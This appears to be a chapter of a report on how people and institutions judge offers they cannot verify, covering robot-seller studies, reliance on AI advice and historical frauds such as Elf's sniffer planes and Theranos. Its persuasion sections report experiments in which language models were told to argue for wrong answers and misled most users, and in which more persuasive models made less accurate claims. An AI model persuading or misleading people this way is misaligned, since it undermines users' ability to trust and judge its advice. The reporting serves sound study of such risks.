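A bigger benefit produced a different result. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car worth about $30,000. The seller was either a man called Tim or a robot called Salesbot. The car was listed at $31,500, and the seller offered it for either $29,900 (about 5% off) or $5,000 (about 85% off) without explaining the discount. Some participants read that the seller set prices alone, and others that the seller needed the manager's agreement.

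Participants rated the robot's self-interest at 2.77 on a seven-point scale and the man's at 5.28. They were about equally suspicious of the two when the discount was small. The large discount increased their suspicion of both, but less for the robot than for the man. The table shows these increases in points, also on a seven-point scale.

| Suspicion of | Increase when the man was selling | Increase when the robot was selling |
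|---|---|---|
| The car | 1.53 | 0.88 |
| The seller | 1.34 | 0.56 |
| The manager | 1.10 | 0.51 |

Yet people were more willing to buy at the large discount. The odds of buying were 2.8 times as high as at the small discount when the man was selling, and 7.5 times as high when the robot was. At the large discount, the odds were 2.25 times as high with the robot as with the man. For example, if half the participants would have bought from the man, about 69% would have bought from the robot. At the small discount, the choice of seller made no detectable difference.

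Extra generosity backfired with the cookies but not with the car, which makes sense if people weigh suspicion against the size of the benefit. Suppose the car is worth $30,000 if it is sound and nothing if it isn't. At $29,900, a buyer expects to gain only if the chance that it is sound is above 99.7%, while at $5,000 a 17% chance is enough. Even if the lower price cut the buyer's confidence from near certainty to 50%, the car would still be a far better deal. The 2 dollars could make up for only a tiny increase in the risk of a poisoned cookie. Lebrun and his colleagues add that a faulty car may seem less of a threat to health, and that dealers often give warranties.

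The researchers think people suspected the robot less than the man because it seemed to have fewer interests of its own. This is plausible, but they analysed responses to the man and the robot separately, so they didn't directly test whether self-interest explains the difference. Participants also rated their suspicions after deciding whether to buy the car, and those who had just agreed to buy it had a reason to think well of it.

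Even if the explanation is right, a robot's lack of self-interest is a poor reason to trust its offer, because a dishonest dealer could program it to sell a stolen car. Some participants seem to have considered this, since they also suspected the manager. Participants were more suspicious of a seller, human or robot, who set prices independently, and rated that seller as more self-interested. However, the seller's independence did not clearly affect whether they bought.

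### Ten dollars to park

In the third study, *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (2026), Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch asked 664 Americans to imagine that a man or a robot in the street pointed out a free parking space. In half of the cases, the man or robot also offered them $10 to park there. Pictures showed the man or one of five robots, ranging from Jibo, which looks like a desk lamp, to Geminoid, a lifelike copy of the man.

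The $10 lowered the share of people who would park there by about 17 percentage points. In the researchers' analysis, added suspicion lowered acceptance by 28 points, and the offer would otherwise have raised it by 11. People were most suspicious of the man, then of Geminoid, and least suspicious of the other four robots, which did not differ clearly. They usually explained the man's offer by what he wanted and the robots' offers by how the robots worked. They were more likely to say that a robot wanted something when it offered money.

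People were generally less suspicious of robots than of other people, but an unexplained gift of $10 increased suspicion of both by about the same amount. Only the dealership study found a clear sign that a generous offer makes people less suspicious when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person, and that they buy more as a result.

Except for the students on campus, participants in these studies made hypothetical choices, and all the robots were simple. People may judge a language model differently, since they can question it at length and many already use one for advice.

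### Does trust match reliability?

People benefit from being less suspicious of machines only if the machines are trustworthy. Research on this question often starts from Lee and See's 2004 article *Trust in automation*, which describes trust as confidence that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and something is at risk. Trust calibration is the match between how much someone relies on a source and how reliable it is. A person is badly calibrated if they follow a system without checking when it is right only 60% of the time, or if they ignore one that is almost always right.

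*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace a record of what people do. A tired employee may follow advice she doesn't trust because checking it would take all evening.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. For advice, these are the equivalents of false acceptance and false refusal. Researchers study under-reliance less, but some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when the model is much more accurate than humans, and explanations don't always change their minds.

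To measure both errors, an experimenter needs to know which advice was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts four outcomes. In the invented example below, an AI system advises a person on 100 questions and is correct on 80 of them.

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 72 (correct adherence) | 8 (detrimental override) |
| Advice is wrong | 12 (detrimental adherence) | 8 (corrective override) |

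This person over-relies on 60% of the wrong answers (12 of 20) and under-relies on 10% of the right ones (8 of 80). If every override leads to the opposite answer, she gets 80 questions right, the same number she would get by always following the system. Her overall score therefore doesn't show that she corrected eight of the system's mistakes and introduced eight of her own.

These counts can still mislead, because someone who agrees with the system might have given the same answer without it. Some experimenters therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this approach to measure how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they keep their own right answer when the AI is wrong. A well-calibrated person would score highly on both measures.

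### Explanations, sources and a confident tone

A system's explanation might help people notice when its answer is wrong, or just make the answer more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults. Each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were right, but participants never found out which. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

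| What Theta provided | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. In signal detection terms, sources improved people's sensitivity, while explanations mainly made them more willing to agree. Participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time, so the benefit might have been larger if they had done so more often.

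People who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is probably because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched what participants already believed. The researchers didn't record participants' own answers before showing them the advice, so they can't tell how much of the agreement came from relying on Theta. The differences between rows are more informative than the percentages.

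Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations had contradictions like this. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had one, and a better system would presumably produce fewer.

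Sources can also mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support. The fraudsters' website reassured one of the Exeter victims in much the same way.

A system's stated certainty can affect how sure people feel about their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people, whose confidence in their decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the system was very certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 5.8 compared with 5.7, and the type of explanation made no detectable difference.

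It is sensible to give more weight to a system's confident answers if it sounds confident more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and sounds confident in 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a confident tone should raise the user's estimate of the chance that an answer is right from 80% to about 86%. If the system sounds confident about everything, the user can't learn anything from its tone.

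### What people learn from a track record

People might judge a machine's advice better if they could watch its performance over time. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half of the time or never, depending on the student. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

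In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer, on a question the student had been unsure about. It changed the minds of 95% of students who had seen it get everything right, 80% of those who had seen it get half right and 61% of those who had seen it get everything wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Students therefore took the model's record into account, but many still followed it after it had been wrong four times in a row.

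A good record also made students easier to mislead. After giving four right answers, the model argued for a wrong one with 24 of the students and persuaded 96% of them. The fake trading platform Maria used exploited the same kind of trust when it paid out her first $200.

Without feedback, people learned almost nothing about the model's reliability. With feedback, they followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two models were equally persuasive. These summary figures are lower than those from the first experiment, probably because some later experiments tested people on questions they had felt sure about. The need for feedback is a serious problem for advice that resembles a credence good, such as a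 recommendation about a career or a legal strategy, because the user may never find out whether it was right.

The students in the first experiment could tell that the worst model was often wrong, but not whether it was misleading them on purpose. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 5.7 to the possibility that it was making honest mistakes and 5.9 to the possibility that someone had told it to mislead them, which was the true explanation.

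People also seem to trust advice from language models more than advice from other people. In the fourth experiment, participants followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time, and a good record increased trust in the model more than in the human. However, the human advisers were other participants, and people might have followed a doctor or an engineer more often.

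### More persuasive than experts

Language models can now be more persuasive than professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several groups, including world championship debaters and professional fundraisers, in experiments with 6,923 people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI system. In three of the four experiments, the partner tried to change their view on a British political issue.

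On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems moved opinions about 6 points further than the debaters. The gap was still about 4 points after the debaters had practised against an AI system and seen what it would have said. The AI systems replied in under a second with messages of nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they were about as persuasive as the debaters who had been coached.

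In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had been raising money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, talking to them increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while talking to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased it by 21 pence. The money was real, but the amount was small, and people may find it easier to give away a bonus than their savings. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect of AI on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of 10 months.

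The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed them down. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants couldn't tell who was misleading them. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

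An earlier study suggests that making a model more persuasive can make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Another method generated at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Where such methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

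### Is a convincing AI system more likely to be right?

Jones's first experiment lets us estimate how much evidence a convincing argument provides. In the final conversations, the model persuaded 76% of students when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a likelihood ratio of about 0.93. If someone thought an offer had a 20% chance of being genuine, and this kind of argument persuaded her that it was, her estimate should fall only to about 19%. The difference between 76% and 82% could easily be chance, so the true ratio may be slightly above 1, but this experiment gives no sign that the ratio is large.

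These models were following instructions to argue for one side. An ordinary assistant usually tries to give the right answer, and on many subjects it succeeds, so its advice can be worth following. How much trust its advice deserves depends on how often it has been right on similar questions, which users can learn only by checking some of its answers. Users who know the subject can also judge the advice better. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

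An AI system's case for its own offer deserves little weight unless it contains something the recipient can check elsewhere. The recipient could also ask the system to argue just as hard for refusing. If the second argument is equally convincing, the first gives no reason to accept. If the second is weaker, that is only modest evidence for accepting, because the system could have argued badly on purpose to get the offer accepted.

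## Why have institutions paid for capabilities that did not exist?

Companies and governments can usually check an offer better than a private person can, because they have engineers, auditors and lawyers. Yet a national oil company, the Iraqi government, an American pharmacy chain and some large investment funds all paid for things that did not work. In most of these cases, someone who understood the subject had objected.

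### Elf's oil-detecting aircraft

In May 1976 the French state oil company Elf-Aquitaine signed a secret contract for a device that supposedly detected oil from the air. Its inventors were Alain de Villegas, a Belgian count with an engineering degree, and Aldo Bonassoli, an Italian electrician. According to The Nation's *Auto Workers and ‘Sniffing Planes’*, Elf initially paid 200 million Swiss francs, then worth more than $80 million, and 250 million more under a second contract in June 1978.

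The best evidence about the affair is a confidential report that France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes, completed in January 1981. Le Monde (1984) printed its conclusions. The invention consisted of Delta, a device carried in the aircraft that was supposed to squeak when it passed over oil, and Omega, which drew pictures on a screen that supposedly showed the deposit. Elf's observers could see only a console in a van, because the inventors kept the important part of Omega under a tent.

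According to the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, the inventors said that their equipment gave off dangerous radiation or was too secret to examine, and threatened to sell it to the Americans if Elf's engineers persisted. They also claimed it could find submerged nuclear submarines, which turned an industrial secret into a military one. But Pierre Mauroy, who published the audit report as prime minister and was a political opponent of those who had approved the deal, said that no defence officials had ever taken part in the trials. The secrecy kept out scientists who could have judged the device, but the president of Gabon apparently knew enough about it to give Elf a drilling permit.

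In the early flights, the device produced maps of known oil fields that closely matched Elf's own. This impressed the executives, but a matching map is good evidence only if the inventors couldn't have seen the original. AAPG says a mole inside Elf gave them the company's data, but the auditors found that Elf's managers had supplied it deliberately.

Drilling should have shown whether the inventors could find oil, but they had an explanation for each failure. A well begun in south-west France in January 1977 went down 4,483 metres and found nothing, and the inventors said it was in the wrong place. Elf's geologists opposed another well in South Africa, but the company spent nearly 600 days and 100 million French francs on it. The drill got stuck about 1,500 metres below the predicted oil, and the inventors said Elf should have gone 200 metres deeper.

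Excuses like these make a failed test much less informative. Suppose a manager thinks the device has a 50% chance of being real, and that a fake would lead to a dry well 90% of the time and a real device only 20% of the time. Two dry wells should then lower his estimate that the device is real to about 5%. If he accepts that a real device might still be crude enough to fail 60% of the time, two dry wells should lower his estimate only to about 31%. Elf would presumably have kept paying if one of the wells had struck oil by luck, or because the inventors had chosen the site using ordinary geological surveys, a scenario the auditors also raised.

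The geologists were told only to cooperate with the inventors. Physicists and computer specialists joined them in June 1978, but their job was to learn how the device worked, and this did not include checking that it worked. Albin Chalandon, who became president of the company in August 1977, was somewhat sceptical, but his predecessor Pierre Guillaumat, who had signed the first contract, remained in charge of the project, and Chalandon had orders to assist him. Chalandon asked the prime minister to approve the second contract in writing. The government in turn relied on information from Elf that the auditors called incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. The boards of Elf and its parent company never heard about the project.

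In February 1979 the industry ministry sent a physicist, Jules Horowitz, to examine the device. Bonassoli liked to show newcomers that Omega could supposedly detect a drawing through a wall. On 24 May, Horowitz secretly bent a ruler into a V and asked him to repeat the demonstration with it. The screen showed a straight ruler. When technicians opened Omega, they found photocopies of the pictures it had just produced.

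AAPG puts Elf's loss between $50 million and $250 million, and TIME's *France* (1984) reports more than $150 million in spending. Le Monde puts the cost at about 800 million French francs, nearly as much as Elf's profit for 1976. In 1984, Elf's managers still thought the gamble had been justified, given what a real device would have been worth. They may have been right about the odds, because if a real device would have been worth 40 billion francs, a 2% chance of getting one was enough to justify spending 800 million.

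But someone who thinks a device has a 10% chance of being real should expect a free and reliable test to save 720 million francs, and Horowitz's test required only a ruler. Le Monde's science writer compared the purchase to poker, where a player puts down a stake to see the other cards. Elf, however, had paid most of the money before it found out whether the device worked.

### A bomb detector made from a golf-ball finder

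James McCormick, a British businessman, sold a hand-held bomb detector called the ADE 651. Judge Hone, who sentenced him to ten years in prison, put his sales at over 7,000 devices, priced from $2,500 to $30,000 (*R -v- James McCormick*, 2013). Each cost less than $50 to make. One invoice showed that Iraq had bought more than $38 million worth in nearly three years, and McCormick acknowledged total sales of more than $50 million. His other customers included Niger, Saudi Arabia and Belgium, according to *British man gets 10 years in jail for selling fake bomb detectors* (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

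Unlike Elf, these buyers could have looked inside the device. It consisted of plastic parts and an antenna connected to nothing, and it found explosives no better than chance. McCormick's first model was a novelty golf-ball finder with a new label. *R v McCormick*, a post on the legal blog View from LL2, quotes the golf-ball finder's brochure, in which the maker asked customers not to enquire how it worked because that was the maker's business. Even a buyer who accepted this could have shown in an afternoon that the device didn't work, by hiding a few explosives and trying to find them with it.

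Bribery may explain why nobody in charge wanted that afternoon. The blog quotes a January 2011 report by an American inspector general, in which an Iraqi official said that 75% of the contract's value had gone in kickbacks to other Iraqi officials. The minister responsible could stop the courts from investigating his staff, and someone had used that power to end an earlier inquiry. The blog applies the 75% to $122 million of Iraqi spending, a figure that is hard to reconcile with the much smaller sales McCormick acknowledged, so the total paid in bribes is uncertain.

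Prices for a similar detector, the GT200, fit the same explanation. Customers who had apparently been fooled, including a United Nations programme, paid as little as $5,000, while some Thai agencies paid up to $48,000. A Thai bomb squad told American diplomats that it had never believed in the GT200 but had orders to use it. The detector's defenders blamed its failures on tired or ill operators.

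In January 2010 the BBC broadcast a laboratory's finding that a card meant to recognise explosives held only an anti-theft tag of the kind shops use. Britain banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan, and police arrested McCormick. But some checkpoints were still using the detectors when he went to prison in 2013, according to the BBC's *Fake bomb detector seller James McCormick jailed*. Hone could not connect any particular death to them, but he was sure that the false sense of security had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries.

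### Walgreens and the blood test

The pharmacy chain Walgreens began talks in 2010 with Theranos, a Californian company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, promised to run a wide range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Walgreens eventually put in $140 million, and Theranos opened testing centres in about 40 of its shops. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, alleged in 2018 that Theranos's own machine had performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests on offer. Theranos ran the rest on other companies' equipment or sent them to outside laboratories.

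Walgreens had hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, to assess Theranos's technology. The journalist John Carreyrou writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Theranos, which was protective of its trade secrets, refused to show Hunter its laboratory. It also turned down his proposal to compare its results for 50 patients with those of Stanford's hospital. Hunter told Walgreens about his doubts, but an executive replied that the company couldn't risk losing the deal to CVS, its main rival, and then finding out that the technology was real. When Theranos objected to Hunter's questions, Walgreens stopped bringing him to meetings.

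The executives also had documents that seemed to answer the doubts. Scientists at Johns Hopkins University had met Holmes and written a favourable summary without testing the machine. Another report carried the logo of the drug company Pfizer. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added the logo herself. A Pfizer scientist who had looked into Theranos testified that he found its answers evasive.

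Former employees helped John Carreyrou expose Theranos in the Wall Street Journal in October 2015. Walgreens ended its partnership with the company in June 2016, and in January 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

### Madoff and the regulators

Bernard Madoff's offer was attractive because the returns were steady. One fund that invested its clients' money with him reported only seven losing months in more than fourteen years. He said he earned the returns by trading shares and options, but he treated the details as proprietary and discouraged some funds from naming him. Clients saw only their statements, which his staff invented.

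Harry Markopolos, an analyst whose employer had asked him to copy Madoff's strategy, first warned the SEC in 2000. In a longer warning in 2005, he pointed out that there weren't enough options for Madoff to be doing what he claimed. He also asked why Madoff let other funds keep the large fees on their clients' money and took only trading commissions. If the strategy had worked, Madoff could have borrowed the money and kept the profits.

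The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had conducted two investigations and three examinations. Its staff never confirmed with an independent party that Madoff was making the trades. During one examination they drafted a letter requesting trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.

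In the 1992 case, the SEC made two accountants return $441 million that they had raised from the public and invested with Madoff. Madoff produced the money, which reassured the SEC staff, and they did not find out where he got it. The fake platform reassured Maria in the same way by letting her withdraw $200.

Madoff confessed in December 2008, after clients frightened by the financial crisis asked to withdraw about $7 billion that he didn't have. Statements to all his clients showed a total of about $65 billion.

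### Fear that a rival will buy first

Elf worried that the sellers would go to the Americans, and Walgreens worried that CVS would get the deal instead. Anyone can threaten to sell to a rival, so the threat is no evidence that a product works, but it makes it riskier to refuse one that might.

Fear of a rival can make a bad purchase look sensible. In an invented example, a technology costs $140 million and has a 10% chance of being real. If it is real, it would be worth $1 billion to the buyer, or would cost the buyer $1 billion in lost business if a rival got it instead. Buying at once loses $40 million on average, but refusing loses $100 million on average if the rival then buys it.

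A free and reliable check is still better than either. Even if the delay gives the rival a 50% chance of buying first, checking loses only $7 million on average. Walgreens therefore had good reason to take Theranos seriously, but only a weak reason to ignore its own consultant. Buying at once could be the better choice if the delay were longer or the check less reliable.

Individual victims face similar pressure when they receive a letter with a deadline. They can usually tell that a stranger invented it, but companies really do compete for new technology, and a manager who worries about a rival may well be right.

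### Doubts that never reached a decision

An individual who doubts an offer can act on that doubt, but in an institution the people with doubts may not have the power to act on them. Eve had doubts about Michael and could stop paying him. At Elf, the geologists had doubts, but only Guillaumat had the power to act. The Thai bomb squad couldn't refuse to use its detector, and Hunter could only advise.

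Secrecy makes this separation worse. Fraudsters have to persuade individual victims to hide an offer from their families, and that request might seem odd. But companies routinely sign confidentiality agreements, so a request to keep experts out can pass for ordinary caution. Secrecy also stops doubters from finding one another. Nobody had told Elf's directors about the project, so they couldn't ask the geologists about it.

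### Checks that someone else had supposedly made

Elf's managers never investigated the inventors' backgrounds. They took comfort from the people who had vouched for the inventors, including a former French prime minister, an Italian cardinal and the president of the Union Bank of Switzerland, who also chaired the inventors' company. The managers didn't discover until June 1979 that this company had no connection with the bank or with the financiers who had supposedly backed it.

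The auditors also asked why the backers, if they really believed the invention could find oil anywhere, had let Elf have it for so little. Elf could have asked the same question in 1976. The backers appeared to gain nothing immediate from the deal except the return of $8 million they had advanced to Villegas.

When Walgreens assessed Theranos's blood-testing technology, it relied on a review by Johns Hopkins and a report falsely presented as Pfizer's. Each failed SEC examination of Madoff made his fraud more convincing, because many of his investors knew that the agency had examined him and found nothing, and he reminded hesitant ones of this himself.

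If ten investors check independently and each has a 50% chance of detecting a fraud, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 times. If nine of them rely on the first investor's check, all ten will miss it half the time. In both cases, an outsider sees only that ten respectable institutions have invested. A list of customers is therefore weak evidence unless the buyer knows what each customer tested.

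### Other people's money

Levy argues that fraud victims pay partly to keep a pleasant fantasy going, and the same could be true of an executive who dreams of making his country rich in oil. But unlike Eve, who spent her own savings, Guillaumat was spending Elf's money.

Someone who decides for an institution weighs his own gains and losses, which may differ from the institution's. Suppose a successful project would be worth $5 million to the manager who sponsors it, and a failed one would cost him $500,000 in lost pay and reputation. On average, he gains by backing it if its chance of success is above about 9%, even if the company needs a 20% chance to break even. Once the project is under way, stopping it means a certain loss for him, so he may want to continue even when success is very unlikely. By contrast, a civil servant who gets no credit for a success but loses his job after a failure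 will refuse many good offers.

A bribe benefits an official whether or not the device works. The senior officials behind the Iraqi purchase may therefore have had little faith in the detectors, although soldiers trusted the devices with their lives. In the French case, the auditors concluded that Guillaumat had acted in good faith and believed in the device until early 1979. His position may have affected what he believed as well as what he did. Paul Alba, who had run much of the project for Elf, told the auditors even after the fraud was exposed that there might have been "something" in it, because nobody had opened the earliest machines.

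Dividing responsibility also lets each person feel protected by someone else's approval. Chalandon had the prime minister's signature, the prime minister had Elf's assurances, and the finance director had written orders from the company's president. These approvals were genuine, but none included evidence that the device could find oil.

Institutions can be as ashamed as individuals after being deceived, and much better at hiding it. Elf recorded the repayment of a 200-million-franc Swiss loan as research spending. The head of the audit office destroyed its copies of the report in 1982. The French Sénat later complained in a budget report that the audit office had given Parliament Elf's results without correcting them for the hidden spending. According to AAPG, Elf even drilled another well in Spain in the summer of 1980, more than a year after Horowitz's test with the bent ruler. Elf had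 used the aircraft to choose the site, and the drill went through 1,128 metres of volcanic rock without finding any oil.

### How often does this happen?

Inquiries and trials leave detailed records of purchases that ended in scandal. When a secretive inventor turns out to be right, the invention becomes an ordinary product and nobody investigates the purchase. Records of these scandals can therefore show how institutions come to accept false offers, but not how often they do, or how often the same behaviour leads to a good purchase.

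This makes it hard to know how much weight to give the warning signs. Elf's inventors and Theranos both refused to let outsiders inspect their machines, but the Wright brothers, whose aeroplane worked, also refused to show it to governments before signing a contract. A buyer might start by thinking an inventor has a 20% chance of being genuine. If 95% of frauds and 60% of genuine inventors refuse an inspection, a refusal should lower that estimate only to about 14%. If just 5% of genuine inventors refuse, the estimate should fall to about 1%.

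Nobody seems to have measured these percentages. A defence ministry or a large company could record every secret invention people offer it, including the ones it turns down, and check ten years later which ones worked.

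## How can a buyer test a capability whose workings stay hidden?

An honest inventor may need to keep a method secret so that buyers can't take it without paying, and a fraudster can claim the same need. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay for it. Arrow thought patents could give only partial protection, because using an idea reveals some of it and employees take what they know to other firms.

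A buyer who can't inspect a secret process may estimate its value from what similar information has usually been worth. If one secret process in ten works, and a working one is worth $1 million, he will pay at most $100,000 for any of them. The owner of a working process may then prefer to keep it, as the owner of a good used car may when buyers can't tell it from a bad one.

A buyer can test what the capability produces without examining how it works. The US Army eventually bought its first aeroplane this way, after turning it down twice.

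### The aeroplane the Army turned down

In January 1905, Wilbur and Orville Wright (1905) wrote to their congressman that they had made 105 flights the previous year, including two of five minutes each. They offered the government either finished machines or everything they had learned, with a licence to use their patents. The War Department's Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that it couldn't pay for experiments, which the brothers hadn't asked it to do, and that their machine did not yet seem practical. According to Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers*, a biography that reprints the letters, the Board evidently took the brothers for cranks. The Board had some excuse, because it received many such proposals and the Army had already spent $50,000 on a flying machine by the scientist Samuel Langley that failed in 1903.

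On 5 October 1905 the brothers flew 24 miles in 38 minutes. Four days later they made the Army a second offer, with payment due only after trial flights. The machine would have to fly at least 25 miles at 30 miles per hour, and the price would depend on how well it did. The Board asked for drawings and descriptions that would show how the machine was built. But the design was a large part of what the brothers had to sell, so they faced Arrow's problem. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1905) told his friend, an engineer, that the brothers had never intended to show the machine before reaching an understanding about its purchase.

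The brothers then asked the Board to name its own conditions for a trial. It declined to name any until someone built a machine that could fly level and carry a person, which the brothers had already done.

This was a poor decision even for officials who thought the Wrights were probably cranks. The Army would have paid nothing for a machine that failed, so it risked little more than the cost of the trial. If that cost was $1,000 in officers' time, and a working aeroplane was worth $100,000 more than its price, a trial made sense at any chance of success above 1%.

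In a later letter to Chanute, Wright (1908) wrote that the real difficulty had been convincing army officials that any aeroplane could be practical. He thought the troubles of French experimenters had hurt the brothers more than the French successes had, because each failure made aeroplanes seem less likely to work. As in Arrow's argument, buyers who couldn't judge the Wrights' machine itself judged it by how other aeroplanes had performed.

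### Forty-one bids

The Board wrote to the brothers again in 1907, after President Theodore Roosevelt's office sent the War Department a magazine clipping about them. The brothers asked for $100,000, which was more than the Board had, and lowered their price to $25,000 by the end of the year. In December the Army advertised for bids.

The U.S. Army Signal Corps' *Signal Corps Specification, No. 486* left most of the design of a flying machine to its maker. The machine had to carry two people, stay in the air for an hour and average at least 36 miles per hour over a measured course. The Army would pay the full price for 40 miles per hour, with 10% more for each mile per hour above that, up to 44, and 10% less for each mile per hour below it. The maker had to pay for the trials and would receive nothing until the machine passed.

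The Army received 41 bids for a flying machine, according to Dayton History Books. An aeronautics magazine had doubted that it would get any acceptable ones, since an inventor with such a machine could ask the government for almost any sum. Each bidder had to send a deposit of 10% of his price, and only three did. J. F. Scott of Chicago asked $1,000 for his machine, Augustus Herring $20,000 and the Wrights $25,000.

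Officials thought only the Wrights had a practical machine, but the rules favoured the lowest bid. William Howard Taft, the secretary of war, suggested accepting all three bids, because the Army would have to pay only for machines that passed. Roosevelt promised money from an emergency fund in case all three did. One of the other bidders soon withdrew. The other, Herring, had hoped to win the contract with his lower price and get the Wrights to build the machine for him, but they refused.

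The Army therefore never had to decide which bidder to believe, but its officials needed almost three years to take aeroplanes seriously enough to hold a trial.

The specification also required the winner to post a bond equal to the full price. Chanute (1908), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, thought this unreasonable for something nobody had yet done, and advised Wilbur to refuse or ask for far more money. If building and testing the machine cost $5,000, a seller with no bond could expect a profit at any chance of success above 20%. If he also stood to lose a $25,000 bond, he would need a chance above 60%. A heavy guarantee discourages frauds, but also honest sellers who aren't sure they can deliver. The Wrights bid after the War Department reassured them about the bond.

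*The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909* (Bradsher, 2019) describes the trials. In September 1908 the Wrights' machine made nine flights that met some of the requirements. On the next flight a propeller cracked and the machine crashed, injuring Orville and killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The brothers returned the following summer with a rebuilt machine. On 27 July 1909 Orville flew with a passenger for more than 72 minutes, and three days later he averaged 42.583 miles per hour. The Army paid $30,000 for the machine.

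### Deciding who bears the loss

When a buyer pays only for results, a successful trial shows that the seller could do what he promised at least once, and the seller bears most of the cost if he fails. The buyer can still lose something, as Selfridge's death shows. Sellers who can't afford to work unpaid until the trial can't take part, however good their idea is.

The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a result. The Wrights and the Signal Corps both thought the bonus would include fractions of a mile per hour, but government lawyers decided that it covered only whole ones, and that a machine even a hundredth of a mile per hour short of 40 would lose a full 10%. Their reading cost the brothers about $1,460 of bonus, and could have cost them more if Orville hadn't brought a faster machine in 1909.

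Escrow helps when buyer and seller fear that the other will not keep their word. A third party holds the buyer's money and releases it when the seller has met the terms. In December 1905 the Wrights agreed to sell an aeroplane to a French syndicate for $200,000. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, the syndicate had to deposit $5,000 with the Paris branch of J.P. Morgan by February and the rest by April. The brothers would go to France and fly only after the full sum was deposited. They could show the machine knowing the money was there, and the French would owe nothing if it failed to perform.

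A French commission came to Dayton, saw no flight and still recommended the purchase. But a crisis over Morocco had passed, and the French government no longer wanted to spend so much. It asked for another year and for a guarantee that the machine would reach 600 feet, and the Wright brothers refused. The contract let them keep the $5,000 if the French never paid the rest.

Escrow protects the buyer only if whoever holds the money is trustworthy. A fraudster who can build a fake trading platform can also build a fake escrow company, so the buyer should choose the holder or at least check it independently. The terms also have to be clear enough for an outsider to apply. For example, a bank can tell whether an aeroplane has flown 25 miles, so that can be a condition of payment, but it can't judge whether a consultant's advice was wise.

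A warranty is a costly signal, and it also reduces the buyer's loss if the product fails, provided that he can collect. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and is worth $500,000 if it works. Without a warranty, buying it is worthwhile only if the chance that it works is above 20%. If a refund for failure were certain, any chance would be enough. If the buyer expects to get that refund only half the time, the chance must be above about 11%.

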